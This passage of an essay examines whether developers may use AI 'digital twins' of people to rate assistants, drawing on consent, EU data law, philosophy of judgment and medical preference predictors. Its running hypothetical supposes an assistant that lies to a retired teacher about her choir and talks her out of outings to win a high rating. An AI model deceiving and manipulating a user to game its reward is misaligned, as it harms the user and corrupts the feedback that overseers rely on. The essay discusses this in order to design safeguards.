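Fell then gave the participants and their agents a new survey built around five energy scenarios. Some agents took the same side as their person throughout, while others disagreed almost every time. The agents matched their people best on questions where the participants mostly agreed, and so where knowing the individual mattered least. People sometimes chose "neither", but the agents never did, and the agents gave strong answers more often. On a question about slowing the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available, whenever a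 person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents emphasised the benefits to the grid.

Correcting an agent didn't reliably help it match the participant's answers to new questions. One participant had opposed cheaper energy tariffs for poorer households, and the revised description recorded this. In the later survey, the agent opposed a proposal involving such tariffs, but the participant was neutral.

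Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had watched the agent improve, and by the end nearly all had seen it give answers they liked. People also tend to value what they have helped to make, and to accept flattering general statements as descriptions of themselves in particular. Above all, no participant could see that the 12 agents resembled one another far more than the 12 people did, because this became visible only when someone compared them all.

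With only 12 participants, the study can't show how common overtrust is, as Fell stresses. It also can't show that taking part caused the trust, because no comparison group received an agent without helping to build it. Participants rated their agents without having seen how the agents had answered the new survey, so they weren't ignoring bad results. Few people have settled views on energy tariffs, so some of the disagreement may come from people changing their minds. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat someone's approval of her twin as proof that the twin is accurate.

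Co-design also lets an agent influence the person it models. Several participants thought the agent's answer was better than their own, and some changed their view to match it. Agreement between the two may therefore mean that the person has learned from the agent, rather than the reverse. That may be harmless in an assistant that helps with energy bills, but it is a serious defect in a twin meant to preserve the teacher's judgment from outside influence, because making the twin may change that judgment. Developers could reduce the risk by completing her interview before she sees any of the twin's answers.

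### Consent, correction and veto

Even when consent is poor evidence of a twin's accuracy, it can show that the teacher allowed the developers to use one at all. Most of Fell's participants wanted to give general consent to future uses of their agents, then hear about each use and be able to opt out. This is sensible for someone who doesn't want to approve every question, but it works only if the notices are specific. The teacher couldn't learn from "We may use your twin to improve our services" that her twin will grade her year and that its grade may replace hers.

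The teacher's consent also can't cover everyone affected. The next assistant will manage other people's days too, and they haven't chosen her or her twin to speak for them. She can authorise a twin to give her opinion, but not to decide what is good for other users. The same limit applies to the paid raters whom companies already use, so it isn't an objection to simulation in particular.

Suppose she now sees the twin's 4 and disagrees. She may want to correct a fact. If she left the choir because her hearing had got worse, for example, the developers should add that to the twin. She may also want to replace the 4 with her own 8. If the developers always allow this and train on the result, the assistant can once again gain by winning her over, and the twin no longer protects against that. It would be better to let her correct the facts and record her disagreement beside the score, and to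 use neither number as the reward until someone has looked into the disagreement.

A veto would let her forbid the developers to use the score at all, but it can distort the results if people mainly veto low scores. Suppose that 500 twins give an assistant a 4 and another 500 give it an 8, so that the average is 6. If 200 users veto a 4 that they consider unfair, the average of the remaining scores is

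(300 × 4 + 500 × 8) / 800 = 6.5.

An assistant that made people feel protective of it would therefore score higher. A user who refuses before the year begins doesn't cause this problem, because the assistant hasn't yet had a chance to influence her. The developers should respect later vetoes too, but if a version receives many of them, they could have independent reviewers investigate it rather than let its average score rise.

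These safeguards suit twins far better than silicon samples. No individual can correct or veto an invented person, so the nearest equivalent for a simulated group is an organisation or a panel of real members that can see the results and has the power to stop their use.

### What the law offers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, already gives people some power over decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Luo and colleagues ask for similar powers, as does Neuman.

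A company that only produces a score can still be covered by Article 22, even if somebody else makes the final decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise she might have had no effective remedy, since the agency would have made no decision and the lender would not have known how the score was calculated.

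The ruling closes one of the gaps in responsibility. If a contractor's twin effectively settled whether someone received a service, the contractor couldn't avoid responsibility simply because another company acted on the result.

Training an AI system is different because the twin's score of 4 is a judgment about the assistant, not the teacher. It isn't used to refuse her a loan or end a contract. The developers combine it with thousands of other scores to adjust a model that many people will use, so its effect on her may be negligible. Article 22 protects individuals against decisions aimed at them, so it probably doesn't apply to ordinary training on twins' scores, even though the combined effect on users could be large.

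The answer could change if the developers used the score to control her own assistant. Suppose the twin's score of 4 automatically locked her assistant into filling her calendar and refusing her requests for free mornings. That would be a decision about her, and if she depended on the assistant for her medical appointments or her money, the decision's effects might well be significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

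Other parts of the same law apply even when Article 22 doesn't. The teacher's interview is personal data, so she can ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected and, in some circumstances, have it erased. But if the developers delete her interview after training, the 4 will still affect how next year's assistant behaves.

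## Whether being judged through a model of oneself offends dignity

Suppose the developers have met every demand of the law and of careful critics. The retired teacher knows about her twin, a named person answers for its scores, and it has never yet been wrong about her. She might still object to its score being used in place of her own rating. She could say that the developers have treated her judgment as a fact about her, to be worked out from evidence as an insurer works out her life expectancy. But a judgment is something she does. She weighs up her year, reaches a verdict, and can defend it or take it back. Her *dignity*, in the sense that matters here, is her standing as someone who makes up her own mind and answers for the result.

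The political scientist James Bisbee, who compared ChatGPT's simulated voters with real ones, has a similar reaction to simulated polls. He told Mother Jones that he could not feel comfortable using a simulated human to study humans, and added, "There is something first-order wrong about that." We can't tell from his discomfort who has been wronged, or how. Three philosophers made arguments for other purposes that help answer those questions.

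### A judgment as an act

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran distinguishes two ways of answering a question about one's own mind. Suppose a friend asks the teacher whether she will go back to the choir in September. She could treat this as a question of fact, recall that she kept two of her last five resolutions, and put the chance at 40%, but she would still have to decide. Or she could think about the singing, the dark evenings and her hearing, and make up her mind.

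Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. As he nears the tables, he can regard his resolution as a psychological fact and ask how likely he is to keep it. Even if the evidence is encouraging, the resolution restrains him only as long as he stands by it, and evidence about his character can't replace that commitment.

A twin can only predict a person's judgment, and this affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose the teacher gives her year an 8 partly because she believes the choir has disbanded. If she learns that it still meets, she has a reason to reconsider and may lower the 8 to a 5. If the twin predicts a 4 when she gives an 8, the twin is wrong, and the developers have a reason to fix it. When they record the 4 as her rating instead, they treat her 8 as the error.

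Moran writes about self-knowledge, and his argument is compatible with people predicting one another. Friends do this whenever they choose a present, and being understood so well can be a pleasure. Moran shows that a prediction differs from a judgment even when the two agree, but this doesn't explain why it would be wrong to use one in place of the other.

Ronald Dworkin gives part of the reason in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). John Rawls had argued that just principles are those people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. If he learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday.

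Dworkin thought hypothetical agreement could be a good way to show that a rule is fair, even though it doesn't bind anyone. In another of his examples, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the pack is a card short. One of them expects to win and refuses to abandon the hand. The others can point out that, before the game, he would have accepted a rule that a hand is abandoned if the pack is short.

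The twin's rating of 4 may likewise be good evidence that something went wrong with the teacher's year, but it doesn't have the effects of her own verdict. If she gives the assistant an 8 and critics later attack it, the developers can fairly reply that she was asked and was content. They can't say this if the 8 was only predicted, even if it is exactly what she would have said. The objection therefore applies to favorable predictions as much as to unfavorable ones.

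Many thinkers have held that people are free when their true or rational selves govern them, rather than their passing desires. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that a ruler could then claim to know people's true selves better than they do, and coerce them in the name of their own freedom. Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified, but rejected the further claim that they have therefore chosen it. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a man would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses.

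If the developers tell the teacher that they won't train on her 8 because they think the assistant misled her, they have overruled her, perhaps rightly, and she can argue with them. Telling her that her *real* rating is a 4 makes her appear to agree with them. Berlin's warning applies most strongly to a twin that estimates what she would have thought without the assistant, because she is no longer that person. Moran and Dworkin have better arguments than Berlin against a twin that forecasts what she would say if asked today.

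### Overridden, ignored or copied

The teacher could have any of three complaints, and a better model would affect each of them differently:

| Complaint | What has happened | Would a more accurate twin help? |
|---|---|---|
| She was overridden | She said 8, and the developers counted a 4 as her rating | Only if accuracy means matching what she says |
| She was ignored | Nobody asked her, and the twin supplied the number | No |
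| She was copied without leave | Somebody built the twin without her permission | No, and it may make things worse |

If the developers ask for her rating and then discard it, they have overridden her but not ignored her. If they never ask, and the twin gives the 8 she would have given, they ignore her without overriding her. A company could also secretly build a twin from her emails to try out a product, then ask her opinion and act on it, in which case it would copy her without ignoring or overriding her.

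A twin that always predicted what she would say could never override her. But the developers wanted a twin as protection against manipulation, and it protects her only when its score differs from hers. Relying on it in those cases overrides her.

Not consulting people is often harmless. Mother Jones gives the example of a soda company choosing whether to advertise regular or cherry cola. If the company simulates its customers, it doesn't wrong the millions it didn't ask, because none of them had a claim to be consulted. Someone does have such a claim when the question is mainly about her own life, or when others will present the answer as hers. Both conditions hold for the teacher, but neither holds for any particular retired teacher when the developers use a silicon sample and describe it honestly. Bisbee's discomfort may therefore have more to do with the purpose of a poll than with an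 affront to individuals.

*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) gives the complaint about copying its most detailed treatment, mapping the choices that developers make when they build systems to imitate people. A crude imitation may misrepresent someone or damage her reputation. But Olteanu and colleagues think that many other ethical and legal problems are more likely with a faithful imitation, particularly when the person has little control over it. A recognisable copy of an actress's voice, unlike a generic female voice, takes something that was hers to sell or withhold. Some people also fear that replicas threaten their individuality, a worry called *identity fragmentation*.

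Whether a copy wrongs someone also depends on why it replaces her. Olteanu and colleagues distinguish three purposes:

- *Relieving* her spares her drudgery or harm, as when a model labels hateful messages so that nobody has to read them.
- *Substituting* for her covers for her when she is unavailable or wants to delegate, usually with her knowledge and for her benefit.
- *Displacing* her takes over her role to save somebody else money or time, often at her expense.

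The same twin could serve any of these purposes. It relieves the teacher if it takes her place in distressing test conversations, and substitutes for her if she uses it to fill in routine questionnaires. It displaces her if the developers stop asking her because the twin is cheaper. An earlier version of the paper, by Olteanu and colleagues (2025), cites replacing human survey respondents as an example of displacement. That seems right for paid respondents who lose work, but less clear for people who were never going to take part.

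Olteanu and colleagues also rank how much control a person may have over her copy. The levels run from no control, through being consulted, being included and controlling some decisions, to owning the copy outright. They treat what she controls as a separate question. The teacher might decide whether a twin exists and what goes into it, yet have no say over who may question it. Someone who agreed to a twin for testing calendar software could then learn that the developers had used it to judge her year. Olteanu and colleagues expect more control to ease worries about consent and privacy, but not about identity fragmentation. Their framework classifies the design choices but is not a moral theory, and they say that experiments have yet to show how each choice affects people's concerns.

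### Patients who cannot answer

Hospitals have long had to make decisions for patients who can't speak for themselves. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped and whose brain went too long without oxygen. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

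In many places, the relatives of a patient who cannot decide for herself should make a *substituted judgment*, which means choosing as she would if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others ought to act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

Relatives often misjudge what a patient would want. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed studies that compared relatives' guesses with patients' own answers about hypothetical illnesses, and found that the guesses were wrong about a third of the time. Earp and colleagues put relatives' accuracy only slightly above chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically better. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) overstates the finding by calling relatives no more reliable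 than chance. Many relatives also find the responsibility very distressing.

Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, their values and the treatment they would want in various illnesses. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which wishes, then estimate how likely a particular patient would be to want a particular treatment.

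In *Messy autonomy* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John finds it troubling to rely on predictors of patients' preferences in life-or-death cases, and discusses Nathaniel Sharadin's suggestion that they disrespect patients' autonomy. A patient chooses for reasons, and she may resent doctors inferring her choice from her age or the region where she was born. A devout woman, for example, might accept an inference from her religion but not one from her age.

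Wendler and his co-authors reply that a predictor uses such facts as evidence of a patient's wishes, not as reasons for them. If people from one region refuse aggressive treatment more often, a patient's birthplace helps doctors guess her wishes, without any claim that it justifies them. They also imagine a game show in which a husband wins a million dollars if he correctly guesses all his wife's medical preferences. She would presumably want him to use whatever method works, even if it relied on facts she would never consider herself.

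The reply answers the complaint about reasons. But prediction seems innocent in the game show partly because the husband is only guessing his wife's preferences, not acting on them. If he authorised an operation on her without asking her, while she sat in the next room, the accuracy of his guesses would not excuse him.

### A twin trained on the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded to the autonomy objections by proposing a *personalised* predictor. Developers would further train a language model on a patient's emails, medical records, social media posts or questionnaire answers. This would produce a "digital psychological twin" that doctors could question about the patient's likely wishes. It could also estimate how certain the patient was and how far she would want her family involved. If S's writing suggested that she would want tube feeding to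 continue, the twin could predict this even if most women like her would refuse it.

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, object that such a model would not understand a patient's reasons and might fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer that nobody requires relatives to understand a patient's reasons. If a grandfather once told his family that he would refuse treatment in a coma with little hope of recovery, they can respect his wish without knowing why he held it.

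Starke and Jox have since helped build their own predictor, which does not use a language model. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used data that hospitals would probably have, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best model's accuracy was 70.6%. How impressive that is depends on how divided the participants were, and the result concerns only one decision.

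Earp and colleagues hope for greater accuracy. They cite the 85% that Park and colleagues first reported for interview-based twins, and say that similar accuracy in medicine would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the 85% is normalised and relatives' scores are raw, so the two can't be compared directly.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised patient preference predictor (P4) can't do what it is supposed to do. If a patient's records contain clear evidence of her wishes, her family can read that evidence. If the records don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people, in a voice that sounds like hers. Training also removes the context of a remark, such as whether she was joking or whom she was talking to.

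Marchegiani would use AI to search the patient's records and show her family the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and sources. This largely answers the dignity objection, because the family would be interpreting things the patient really said. However, a model may draw an inference from many faint clues, each of which would mean little to a relative on its own. But a family that can't see how the clues led to the answer can't tell such an inference from a plausible guess.

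Another difficulty is that patients care how others decide for them as well as what they decide. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, imagines Adam, who is unconscious after a brain haemorrhage and has long wanted his estranged mother to have no say over his treatment. She alone correctly believes that he would refuse life support. If the doctors respect his wish about who decides, he gets the treatment he would have refused. If they use a predictor that gets his wish about treatment right, they respect that wish, but he may also have had strong views about predictors. They could use the predictor to estimate whether he would have accepted it, but then they would need to know whether he would have accepted this second use, and so on. Mainz doesn't conclude that doctors should give up on prediction, since ignoring Adam's preferences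 would respect him even less.

Berlin's worry applies to what the predictor is meant to predict. Earp and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that it should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, rather than the one she would have chosen. Their example is a patient so afraid of needles that she would have refused an injection she needed. This is a reasonable way to decide how to treat an unconscious patient well. But it no longer predicts her choice, and doctors who described the result as her choice would be doing what Berlin condemned. If she were awake and competent, they could try to persuade her, but her deeper values wouldn't entitle them to inject her without her consent.

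### When the person is awake

Much of what makes prediction acceptable for S depends on her being unable to answer. She has given no verdict that could be overridden, and nobody is ignoring her, because she can't be asked. Of the three complaints, only the one about copying remains, and permission given in advance can meet it. The hospital precedent therefore supports predicting people who can't answer, but it can't show that overriding or ignoring someone is acceptable, because it involves neither.

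A surgeon has to ask a patient who is awake for consent, even when the answer seems certain or a model has predicted it. If a patient wakes and refuses a ventilator, her refusal stands even if a model gave a 90% probability that she would accept it.

The standard of comparison also changes. A predictor that is right 70% of the time may be worth using for S if her husband would be right less often. But someone who is awake can give her own answer, and a forecast of what she decides can't be more accurate than that. Asking her also catches changes that a twin would miss. About 30% of patients change their wishes about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

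*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors by Benzinger and colleagues, draws a distinction that helps to explain the difference. Some people think of autonomy as *sovereignty*, the power to understand one's options and decide, and others as *authenticity*, living in accordance with one's own values. S's sovereignty can't be restored by a predictor or by her husband, but an accurate predictor might bring her treatment closer to her values. The teacher still has her sovereignty, so a developer who offers her only authenticity offers her less than she already has.

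Some of the hospital debate applies to her largely unchanged. She may object to the use of her old emails, as a patient might, and she may have views about whether anyone should model her at all. But asking her would end the regress that troubles Mainz.

The best reply in defense of using the twin is that the developers want to know what the teacher would think if the assistant had never influenced her, and she can no more answer that than S can. This is true, and a good reason to make an estimate. But unlike S, the teacher has a competing view and can explain it.

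The closest medical case is a person with dementia who once asked not to be treated and now seems content. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin argued that her earlier decision should govern because she has lost the capacity to make a new one. Critics object that this means letting a happy person die. But even Dworkin's argument wouldn't give the teacher's earlier self authority over her, because the teacher still has that capacity. His argument also concerns a decision the person actually made, whereas before the year began, nobody asked the teacher to rate it.

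### Proxies, jurors and manipulated judgments

People accept judgments by others all the time, so judgment by someone else can't always be an affront. A shareholder sends a proxy to a meeting, and a jury of strangers decides whether a defendant is guilty. But the shareholder appointed the proxy, who can explain the vote. The jurors give their own verdict and don't claim to say what the defendant would have decided.

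A held-out evaluator's role is much like a juror's. If the evaluator reads the conversations and gives the assistant a 4, the teacher may think the score mistaken or unfair, but nobody has attributed that score to the teacher. The developers could likewise treat the twin's score as evidence for an evaluator to consider. The dignity objection therefore leaves developers free to discount the teacher's 8, and even to train against it, provided that they take responsibility for doing so and don't present the result as her opinion.

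A harder reply is that the 8 may not be her own judgment either. If the assistant lied to her about the choir, that lie was one of her reasons for giving the 8. The 8 would then be as much the assistant's work as hers, and the developers could hardly claim to protect her dignity by counting it.

However, the natural remedy for a lie is to tell her the truth and ask again. Suppose she learns that the choir never disbanded, says she would have gone every week, and changes her rating to 2. Her new rating differs from both the one the assistant obtained and the one the twin predicted, and she can now take responsibility for it. A developer who corrects her rating with a model, without telling her about the lie, protects the training data but leaves her deceived.

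This works less well when the assistant has changed what she likes. She might learn exactly how it talked her out of each outing and still prefer her empty calendar. The developers may think manipulation produced that preference and refuse to reward the assistant for it, but they should record the refusal as their own decision. Using a fixed twin would risk reward lock-in, and respecting her earlier view would not make it her present one.

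### Choosing to be represented by a model

The teacher might be tired of questionnaires and want her twin to answer them. If she understands what it does and can change her mind, using it carries out her decision, much as sending a proxy would. She hasn't been ignored or copied without permission. She could also set terms, such as asking the developers to call her whenever her twin gives a score below 5. Forbidding this to protect her dignity would override her own choice.

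She can't delegate some things to a forecast at all. If a model correctly predicts that she would apologize, she still hasn't apologized. A rating of a chatbot's tone is much less personal than an apology, and a verdict on a year of her life is somewhere in between. Her permission also means less if she has to give it to use the assistant, because she may be accepting the twin only to get access.

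Many people would accept a model in some circumstances. Wendler and colleagues surveyed patients about the original predictor, on the assumption that it would make guesses about their wishes more accurate. If they lost the ability to decide, 54% wanted their families to receive its prediction. Another 18% wanted doctors to follow the prediction unless the family objected, and 7% wanted them to follow it even then. About 15% did not want anyone to use it. Most patients also seem to care more about receiving the right treatment than about who chooses it. Earp and colleagues report that only 21.8% still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what a patient would want.

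Doctors seem more cautious. The survey by Benzinger and colleagues found a wide range of attitudes, and Earp and colleagues describe the respondents as hesitant overall. Many worried that AI couldn't explain its predictions or would make care less individualized, though they also thought it might save time and reduce bias.

These surveys are good evidence against the idea that everyone finds prediction degrading. But they asked about a time when the patient could no longer speak, and people who welcome a predictor then may feel differently about one that answers when they can answer for themselves. The survey of patients also concerned a model based on demographic facts rather than a personal twin. Earp and colleagues said in April 2026 that they had not yet published their findings on how accurate a personalised predictor would have to be before patients and relatives would use it. In the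 teacher's case, the developers don't need to wait for survey averages, because they can ask her whether she wants a twin when they interview her to make it.
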